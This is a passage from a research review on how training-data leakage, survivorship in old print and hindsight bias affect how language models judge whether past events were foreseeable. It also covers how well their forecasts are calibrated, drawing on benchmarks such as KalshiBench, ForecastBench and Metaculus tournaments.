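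If an event's description is 80 bytes long, the event's unpredictability adds 1 bit if it had a 50% chance of happening and about 10 bits if it had a one in 1,000 chance. Spread over 80 bytes, the 9-bit difference is only 0.11 bits per byte.

On a separate set of events from Wikipedia, *A Language Model from 1913* found that talkie's average surprise rose from 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.61 after it. Much of the rise probably comes from unfamiliar names and words, and from the training text having covered many of the earlier events. The rise adds about 37 bits for an 80-byte description, so if the improbability of events explained all of it, a typical event would have had a chance of less than one in 100 billion.

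Liu's experiments support this explanation. In the test histories, 17% of the six-character sequences for events up to 1820 also appeared in the training text, compared with between 2% and 4% for events after the 1840s. Surprise started rising before the nominal cutoff of 1840 because the court chronicles that dominated the later part of the corpus ended in 1820.

Familiarity with a style also affected surprise. Accounts of events after 1840 were 17% more surprising to a model trained on books from before 1644 than to the model with the 1840 cutoff. Neither model's training data covered those events, but the second model's data included far more official prose of the same kind.

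A better test would compare two possible outcomes in nearly the same words. For the American election of 1932, researchers could compare "Roosevelt defeats Hoover" with "Hoover defeats Roosevelt". If the model assigns the first sentence twice the probability of the second, a difference of 1 bit, it in effect gives Roosevelt odds of 2:1, or a 67% chance. Because both sentences contain the same names, the names' effect on the probabilities mostly cancels out. talkie would be unsuitable here because it has learned about Roosevelt's presidency. The researchers would also need events that people expected but that never happened, which "On This Day" leaves out.

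### Survivorship in old print

A clean cutoff and a better test would not correct for which old texts survived. Digitised books from Harvard Library supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus. Its builders kept only the Harvard books with a text-recognition accuracy score above 92, which could exclude cheaply printed or damaged books. Their separate pamphlet collection contains five pamphlets. If authors often published speculative forecasts in pamphlets and local newspapers, the corpus may miss most of those forecasts, whether or not they came true.

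The need to date books can also skew a corpus. Liu excluded 825 books whose period could not be determined, and notes that this biases the corpus against poorly documented genres. Nobody has measured whether such losses leave a larger share of correct predictions. To restore failed predictions to a vintage corpus, researchers would first have to find them, perhaps in newspapers and pamphlets that nobody has digitised.

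## How models judge past events whose outcomes they know

A current model's training data usually includes the outcome of the past event it is asked to judge. If the model rates the event as easy to foresee, a skewed record of predictions is only one possible reason. The model may be relying on the recorded outcome, or it may overestimate how likely that outcome had been, as Fischhoff's students did. Either error could occur even if the corpus contained every failed prediction.

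### Telling models to ignore what they know

Sarkar and Vafa tested for lookahead bias with events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied, so a model could succeed consistently only by using information it should not have. In one task, models used a company's earnings calls to identify the risks it faced. Nothing in a call from the autumn of 2019, for example, could justify a warning about Covid-19. In the other task, models named election winners from candidates' biographies. Sarkar and Vafa found lookahead bias in both tasks and also call for training data free of survivorship bias.

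Researchers who test models as forecasters often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these questions, 201 were resolved before all the models' knowledge cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

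Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap either. More than 98% of their written reasoning did not mention later facts, but they still did better on the questions whose outcomes they could have learned. The gap was larger for the three models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). Some of the reasoning did mention later facts. For example, when asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified.

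The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember heavily reported events better and so find them harder to ignore. Even neutral accounts can have this effect. Von der Beck's studies found no hindsight bias in Wikipedia's articles on elections, but a model can still learn who won from a neutral article that names the winner.

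To check whether the earlier questions were simply easier, Li and colleagues looked at forecasts that Metaculus users made in each question's first two weeks. People's average Brier score was 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, barely better than always answering 50%. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' scores make the earlier events look quite predictable, but people had found them about as hard to predict as the later ones. The paper presents the 0.11 as a score under the instruction, but the 0.13 gap between the models' two scores is larger than the gaps it reports elsewhere for that condition, so the 0.11 probably comes from runs without the instruction.

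A comparison of two models with different training cutoffs gave further evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

These results show that models use later knowledge even when told not to. Similarly, people in Fischhoff's second experiment could not disregard an outcome when asked to. The later knowledge might be something other than the outcome, such as an opinion poll from the week before a vote. The study did not vary which predictions the training text contained, so it provides no evidence about the effects of a skewed record.

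### How much leaked knowledge improves a score

A model that does better on events from before its cutoff may also have a legitimate advantage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions decided at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions into earlier and later halves. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score, probably because their general knowledge was less out of date for those questions.

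Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone cannot separate this advantage from leaked knowledge. Suppose a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff is 0.11. Without leaked knowledge it might have scored anywhere from 0.11 to 1, so the leak could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.89. Adding more questions of the same kind would not narrow that range. Human forecasts from the time show how hard the questions were, but not how well the model would have done without the leak. Measuring the leak requires information from outside the test, such as a known cutoff date or a comparable model that cannot have learned the answers.

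They also propose a simple model of how leaked knowledge changes a forecast:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here the honest forecast uses only legitimate information, the outcome is 1 or 0, and w is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the leak affects the answer. If the honest forecast would have had a Brier score of b₀, the leak improves the score by

b₀ × w(2 − w)

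The table applies this to two events that happened, with w = 0.5.

| Honest forecast | Forecast with the leak | Honest Brier score | Brier score with the leak | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

Moving halfway towards the outcome removes three quarters of the error in both cases, but in absolute terms the improvement is 64 times as large for the event that seemed unlikely. Leakage therefore exaggerates predictability most for the most surprising events. Fischhoff found something similar in people, who raised their odds most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

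To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens. The text for one copy included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the text for the other included the same documents with the outcomes removed. They varied how many documents covered each of the 988 questions. The Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64, but did not improve for questions with no documents. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth, although the formula had predicted an even larger gain for the hardest.

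In 83% of the documents the answer was "no", and the copy trained on the answers became more likely to answer "no" in general. This made its forecasts worse on questions decided after the documents' period. The mix of outcomes in training text can therefore affect forecasts of other events, which the survivorship hypothesis also requires. However, the documents reported what had happened, not whether anybody had predicted it. Extra training on a finished model may also have a stronger effect than the same text would have in a full pretraining corpus.

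For models already in use, researchers can look for a sudden change in scores at the training cutoff, or compare the model with one that had no access to the answers. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 of the questions were from before the cutoff. In a separate comparison with other companies' models, none of four leading models showed a significant change at its own cutoff. That comparison could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller effects from leaked answers are possible.

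If researchers can estimate how much leakage improved the average Brier score across all the affected questions, they can add that amount to the measured score. For example, a measured score of 0.12 and an estimated improvement of 0.05 give a corrected score of 0.17. The change in score at the cutoff is not enough for this correction, because it only measures leakage near that date.

### Giving a model the wrong date

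A date alone can bring later knowledge into a forecast, even if nobody asks about a particular event. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) uses US economic figures for 258 months, from January 2005 to June 2026. Each month's figures include only what agencies had published by then. Jia showed the figures to 15 models under four conditions and asked them to suggest eight trading ideas for a given month, saying whether each was a bet on rising or falling prices.

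| Condition | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Revealed | The figures, the date and other context |
| Date only | The figures and the date, without context that could identify the period |
| Masked | The figures, without the date or identifying context |
| Transplanted | The figures with a false date, 66 months from the true one |

Jia then compared 11 crisis months, such as October 2008 and March 2020, with the 36 calm months of 2013, 2014 and 2017. Suppose the model bets on falling prices 10 percentage points more often in the crisis months when the date is hidden, and 30 points more often when the date is shown. The model is given the same figures in both conditions, so the date accounts for the other 20 points.

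The false dates test whether the model is responding to the figures or to what it has learned about the period. Figures from April 2014 show no crisis, so a model that bets on falling prices when they are labelled October 2008 is probably drawing on accounts of 2008. Jia sorts the same answers twice, first by the false dates and then by the true ones. If bets on falling prices are 30 percentage points more common in months labelled as crises, but only 5 points more common in months that really were crises, the effect of the false date is the difference, 25 points.

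True and false dates both had statistically significant effects in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025. The effects were absent in the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure them. The largest effect of a false date was 49.5 points, in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the most affected models, 86% to 100% of answers mentioned the false year.

Knowing about a period did not always change a model's forecasts. Llama 3.1 70B could often recall which way the market had moved, but seeing the date did not significantly change its bets. The date's effect on Qwen3.6-27B varied with numerical precision. It was 19.3 points when the model ran with 8-bit numbers, but only 5.6 points, which could be chance, with more precise 16-bit numbers.

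The experiment shows that many models use knowledge of a period, but it is weak evidence of hindsight bias. Six of the 11 crisis months were September 2008 to February 2009, when newspapers were already full of bad economic news. A model trained only on those newspapers would also associate the dates with falling prices. A better test for hindsight would use months shortly before a crisis, such as the spring of 2007, when few forecasters expected one but later writers have found many warning signs. The results could also arise without a skewed record, since a complete and accurate history would link October 2008 with a crisis.

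### Fischhoff's experiment with models

The closest test of hindsight bias itself is in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A situation of this kind might be someone dropping a glass, with the glass breaking as one outcome. Jhang asked the model for the probability of each outcome in advance. In separate conversations, so the model could not see its earlier answer, Jhang stated that the outcome had happened and asked the model to reconstruct a prediction.

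Only some of these requests included an instruction to set the outcome aside and judge from the situation alone. In another condition, Jhang stated the outcome and repeated the original question. The table gives the results for five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The third column is the sum of two of Jhang's estimates.

| Model | Change in probability when told to set the outcome aside | Change without that instruction | Probability when asked the original question again |
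|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 points | +46.0 points | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

When the models were told to set the outcome aside, none raised its probability estimate noticeably, and most lowered theirs slightly. Fischhoff's students raised theirs by 9.2 points after a similar instruction, though they judged different events. Jhang did not establish why the models' estimates fell. The models may have overcorrected, or they may already have known the situations, which come from a public dataset.

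Without the instruction, three of the models raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points. This could be an extreme form of hindsight bias, but the models may instead have reported that the event had happened, rather than reconstructing a prediction. The same three gave probabilities of 93% to 100% when Jhang stated the outcome and asked the original question again. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort seemed to treat the two questions differently. It gave a stated outcome a 94% chance but raised its reconstructed prediction by only 9 points.

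Although gpt-oss-120b had been told to set the outcome aside, its average probability rose by 6.2 points when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one.

Models may ignore an outcome more easily when it is stated in the prompt than when they learned it in training. An outcome in the prompt is confined to a single sentence, whereas one learned in training may also have affected what the model learned about the people and institutions involved. That would explain why an instruction that largely worked for Jhang failed for Li and colleagues, but the two studies also used different models and tasks. Jhang's experiment provides no evidence about survivorship, because there is no public record of predictions about everyday accidents.

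### Backtests that reveal their answers

A backtest can make events look too predictable even if the model has memorised nothing about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this logical leakage and compares it to a question from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2040.

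A backtest is biased when researchers keep only the questions that already have an answer. Suppose that in 2023 a website posts 100 questions of the form "Will this country have a civil war before 2036?" By 2024, two of the wars have begun and the other 98 questions are still open. A backtest run in 2024 can include only the two answered questions, and both answers are yes. A model that always predicts yes on questions with distant deadlines would get a perfect score.

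Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had been decided early in this way and so needed no forecasting. They recommend using a question only if researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test.

Questions written after an event can also hint at its outcome. Some researchers generate them from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judge that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

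Deciding what to ask is often a large part of forecasting. In 2018, a forecaster could have asked about hundreds of diseases, wars and bankruptcies. Someone writing test questions in 2021 knows to ask about a coronavirus. Even if the model answers with a sensible probability, its good score would not show that anyone in 2018 could have known to ask that question.

The loss of later text can also distort a backtest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, people could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But reporters write few articles about a company after it closes, so a dataset based on 2025 news will probably omit the question. This survivorship bias in the test removes cases where a forecaster who expected business as usual would have been badly wrong.

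Search engines can cause a similar distortion when a model looks up old articles. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suspect that the search engine ranks old pages partly by what became important later. Even if the early record is not skewed and every page is genuine and correctly dated, such a ranking would give a reader the impression that people in 2018 were already paying attention to the institute.

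### A direct test against recorded forecasts

Li and colleagues compared models' predictions of events with people's early forecasts, but they did not ask the models to judge how foreseeable the events had been. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model, "On 1 March 2022, what probability would well-informed forecasters have given to this event happening by December?" They could then compare its answer with the forecast that a site such as Metaculus recorded on that date.

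The questions should come from a complete register and include events that did not happen. For each question, the researchers would calculate how much more probability the model assigns to the actual outcome than forecasters did at the time. The table shows three invented cases.

| Recorded forecast that the event would happen | Model's estimate of that forecast | Did it happen? | Extra probability given to the actual outcome |
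|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | Yes | +25 points |
| 70% | 75% | Yes | +5 points |
| 30% | 15% | No | +15 points |

The average is +15 points, so this model would be exaggerating how clearly people foresaw the outcomes. Including events that did not happen helps separate this exaggeration from a general tendency to overstate probabilities. A model that overstates every probability by 10 points would score +10 when the event happened and −10 when it did not, so with equal numbers of each, its average would be zero.

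If the differences had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, about 200 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average exaggeration of 5 points. Li and colleagues already have early human forecasts for about that many events that happened before the models' cutoffs. The test would need more questions if many of the questions depended on the same election or war.

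A model might also have memorised the recorded forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that training text and search results can include forecasts people made on public platforms. A model could then pass the test on famous Metaculus questions and still exaggerate how foreseeable other events were. The researchers could ask the model directly for Metaculus's figure, and include in the test forecasts that nobody had published before the model's training ended.

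If the models did exaggerate, researchers would need further comparisons to find the cause.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the outcome | Similar models with cutoffs before and after the event |
| Hindsight bias | The same model given a true outcome, a false outcome or none, for events it does not know |
| A skewed record | Models trained with and without the missing failed predictions |

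The last comparison requires the training experiment with restored predictions. An easier but weaker alternative is to measure the survival ratio for several subjects, such as currencies, elections and technology, and see whether a model exaggerates more where the ratio is higher. Researchers would have to account for how accurately the model reports the outcomes in each subject, because heavily reported events may have more leakage and more quotations of successful forecasters.

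Recorded forecasts are also an imperfect measure of how predictable an event was. If people gave an event a 20% chance, it may have been hard to foresee, or they may have overlooked good evidence. The test would therefore show only whether a model misjudges what forecasters expected. To assess how predictable the events were, researchers could add forecasts from the people with the best earlier records, chosen before the outcomes were known. If a model's answers implied that informed observers could have given the actual outcomes an average probability of 90%, but the best forecasters gave them only 65%, the model would probably be overestimating how predictable the events were.

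## Whether models are overconfident about future events

If a skewed record makes a model overestimate how well people can foresee events, its forecasts of undecided events should be too extreme. In the earlier calculation, a survival ratio of 2 made events with a stated probability of 70% appear to happen 82% of the time. A model that learned this pattern might assign a probability of 82% when the evidence supports 70%, and 18% when it supports 30%. Researchers can test this by checking the calibration of forecasts recorded before outcomes are known, which avoids the main flaws of backtests.

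A skewed record need not make a model overconfident about future events. A model could rate past recessions as easy for experts to foresee and still give the next one a moderate probability, because the question contains little evidence. The skew might then affect the model's forecasts only when a question quotes an expert's prediction and the model gives that prediction too much weight.

### KalshiBench and its calibration tables

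Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the knowledge cutoffs Nel lists for the models, and about 40% resolved "yes". The models saw each question and its description but no news. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, while a calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

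Nel's main calibration errors, which range from 12 to 40 percentage points, are less reliable because the prompt was confusing. Nel asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". But Nel also told the models that a model with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in whichever answer it gave. For an event with a 10% chance, a model might therefore write "no, 10" or "no, 90".

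GPT-5.2 evidently reported confidence in its own answer, since it answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%. The calibration tables treat every figure as the probability of "yes", so they count "no, 95" as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. When GPT-5.2's figure was in the top range, 90–100%, 34% of the questions resolved "yes", which Nel reports as GPT-5.2 being correct only 34% of the time. Across all the ranges, the answers counted as correct add up to 121, exactly the number of questions that resolved "yes", whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly.

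DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have sometimes given the probability of "yes" and sometimes their confidence in their own answer. DeepSeek answered "no" 204 times but gave only 42 figures below 50%. This should not affect the error rates of 15% to 32%, because they appear to count both "no, 5" and "no, 95" as 95% confidence in "no". Nel's average confidence figures use the same conversion, so subtracting the share of correct answers from them measures overconfidence more fairly.

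| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Difference | Headline calibration error | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 12.0 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 28.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 29.8 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 39.5 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 29.7 | 32.4% |

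By this measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, not 40, and Qwen was slightly worse. All five models were still overconfident. DeepSeek's error rate of 15% is imprecise because it comes from fewer than 50 answers.

Claude mostly gave the probability of "yes", so its calibration table shows the kinds of mistakes it made. The version below combines Nel's ten ranges into five.

| Claude's forecast | Number of questions | Average forecast | Share that happened |
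|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Claude's highest forecasts were too high and its lowest were too low, which is the pattern a skewed record would produce. If nothing else contributed, the survival ratio would have to be about 2 to explain the lowest forecasts and about 4 to explain the highest. But any other cause of overconfidence could produce the same table, and the top row includes only 36 questions.

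### Smaller errors in other tests

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found much better calibration with questions from the same exchange. Their test, Prophet Arena, covers 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. For each event, models gave a probability for every listed outcome, such as each team that might win a championship. Among the five models they highlight, average calibration error ranged from 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 6.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 6.9 for market prices read as probabilities. Weaker models among the 23 in the study had errors of up to about 20 points.

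Yang and colleagues also plot calibration curves for their best- and worst-calibrated models. The best, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Claude made serious errors at those levels in KalshiBench.

The models in Prophet Arena had the extra help of recent news and the current market price. On a sample of 100 events, they did best with both and worst with neither. A model that overestimates how predictable events are could still give sensible answers by staying close to the price. But copying the price exactly would not explain the results, because the highlighted models were better calibrated than the market.

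About 76% of the events were from sports. The web has nearly complete records of who won and lost, so a model can learn how often favourites win even if most failed predictions by commentators have vanished. Yang and colleagues report similar results after giving the other subjects more weight.

An average error can also hide overconfidence on difficult questions. If 80% of a model's forecasts concern long shots and are off by 1 point, and the other 20% are off by 15 points, the average error is only 3.8 points.

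Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of each question, which comes closer to measuring what the models learned in training. The 3,000 questions came from another prediction market, Polymarket. On those that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216.

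For one of the two Claude Opus models, the study divides the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Here, calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on the share of "yes" outcomes. For the later questions, the calculation is 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The square root of 0.012 gives a typical gap of about 11 points. This is similar to Claude's error of 12 points in KalshiBench, although the two studies average the gaps differently.

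For questions that resolved before 2025, whose outcomes Opus could have learned in training, the typical gap was about 15 points. Opus therefore showed no sign of becoming worse calibrated on unfamiliar events, though the margins of error overlap. The four Claude models also made more similar errors on the later questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared hedging, in which the models kept their forecasts near the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Hedging would be the opposite of what the survivorship hypothesis predicts, but the calibration figure alone does not show whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

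Sonnet 4.6 could have learned the outcomes of 480 of the later questions, because they resolved before its listed cutoff. This problem barely affects the Opus models, since at most 51 of the questions resolved before the listed cutoff for any of them.

### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

Recent contests between models and people measure accuracy, which combines calibration with knowledge. A forecaster who is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time gets the same Brier score as one who always says 50%, but only the first is overconfident.

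Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually set the highest human standard in these contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. ForecastBench draws half of its questions from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain it. A high p-value does not prove the two are equal, and the institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

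Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, but here they worked largely alone and made few updates. The institute had already warned that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

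Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices. ForecastBench supplied prices with its market questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated with them at 0.994. But Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters saw prices too. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the supplied prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the prices. None was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the prices in a test without that correction.

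ForecastBench also ran its own simple models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models evidently depended on the price, but their low scores without it do not show overconfidence, because a cautious model that knew very little would also score about 50.

Metaculus avoids two of Good Judgment's objections by recruiting professionals for each tournament and hiding their forecasts from the bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points per question. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point deficit for the bots to a 2.37-point lead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. It had been 20 points in the second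 quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer tournament.

In August 2026, bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

Given these results, the best systems are unlikely to be severely overconfident, because that would have made their scores much worse. They could still be mildly overconfident. Saying 82% when the true chance is 70% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.014, and a forecaster could make up for that with better information.

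*Can AI outpredict humans?*, which covers an older tournament from the third quarter of 2024, lists the five questions on which bots did worst relative to professionals. The bots gave probabilities of 70–75% to events that did not happen, while the professionals gave much lower ones. The bots' forecasts were too high but not extreme, and five questions chosen because the bots did badly on them cannot show how well the bots were calibrated overall.

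### Other causes of overconfidence

After pretraining, developers often train models to give answers that human raters prefer. If raters like confident answers, this post-training could make a model overconfident even if its pretraining corpus contained every failed prediction. Nel suggested this explanation but did not test it. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same questions before and after post-training.

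The way a researcher asks for a forecast can also affect a model's stated confidence. KalshiBench made models choose "yes" or "no" before giving a number, and committing to an answer might have raised their confidence in it. But Yang and colleagues found that most models' calibration stayed stable across different prompts and methods of obtaining probabilities, so wording may have little effect when the request is clear.

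Nel also argues that longer reasoning worsens calibration, perhaps because a model keeps adding arguments for its first guess. The main evidence is GPT-5.2's calibration error of 40 points, most of which comes from misreading its confidence figures. The comparison also uses models from different companies, which differ in much more than how long they reason. Changing the amount of reasoning in one model is more informative. When Metaculus did this in 2025, more reasoning improved the scores of OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 but lowered those of o3. Those scores measured accuracy, so they do not show what happened to calibration.

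Some extreme forecasts are plain mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, describes bots that treated an open question as already resolved and gave near-certain answers. A model without access to news might also give near-certain odds that a chief executive will stay until December because it has no record of her resignation in May. Keeping forecasts between a set minimum and maximum limits the damage from such mistakes, whatever their cause. Among the prize-winning bots in the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% did this, and they tended to score higher than the other winners.

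Comparing subjects with high and low survival ratios would help here too, because a confusing prompt would probably affect all subjects. KalshiBench is too small for this comparison, with only 11 questions on cryptocurrencies and four on economics. Also, nobody has measured the survival ratio for either subject.

### Correcting forecasts without correcting history

Developers can reduce overconfidence without knowing its cause. One method, Platt scaling, applies a formula to a model's forecasts after the model has produced them:

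new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Developers can recalibrate a forecast by replacing its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), x, with a + bx. They choose a and b to fit a set of questions with known outcomes. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 99% becomes 91%. A value of b above 1 would make cautious forecasts more extreme. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this method improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from early 2025. The improvement shows that the forecasts were miscalibrated, but not whether they were too extreme or too cautious.

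The formula changes only the probability that users see. Suppose a model gives a recession a 90% chance because its corpus is full of successful predictions of recessions. The developer can publish 75% instead, but the model may still describe the 2008 crash as obvious beforehand.

Training on resolved questions changes the model itself. The developer asks it for a probability, compares the answer with the outcome, and rewards a low Brier score. If an event's true chance is q and the model says p, its average score over many such events is

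q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a model forecasts a probability p for events whose true probability is q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The model cannot change q(1 − q), so its expected score is best when p = q. Forecasting 82% for events with a 70% chance gives an average score of 0.224, compared with 0.210 for forecasting 70%. Over enough questions, training on this score should therefore reduce inflated forecasts, whether the inflation comes from missing predictions, human raters or something else.

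*AI forecasting in 2026* describes several models trained on resolved questions. One of them, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Because this training rewards only forecasts, it might teach a model to give moderate probabilities when a question looks like a forecasting exercise, but leave its accounts of history unchanged. Or it might teach the model more generally how often confident predictions fail, which could improve those accounts. To find out, researchers could ask a model how foreseeable a set of past events had been, train it on unrelated resolved questions, and ask again.

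Instructions can also offset a skew. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This helps in its tournaments, where 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the second quarter of 2025 resolved "no". A bot that follows this advice may forecast well even if the underlying model overestimates how often dramatic predictions come true.

### What good forecasts rule out

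A well-calibrated system has no large skew left in its forecasts of the kind of event tested. But most of the tests above used questions that resolved within weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about ten-year forecasts, which people have more time to delete or forget. Ten-year forecasts that models make in 2026 can't be scored until 2036.

Good results may not extend to other kinds of question either. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. Both people and AI have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a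 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one. Since human forecasters made the same error, it is weak evidence of a fault in the models' training text.

A model can also forecast well while being wrong about the past, so a good forecasting score does not establish that its account of history is accurate. Yang and colleagues tested models on 100 Kalshi events from before their cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything it recalled about politics and the weather was false. When given news and prices, it still had a Brier score of 0.197 on future events, close to the market's 0.187. The memory test covered only what had happened, not how foreseeable it had been.
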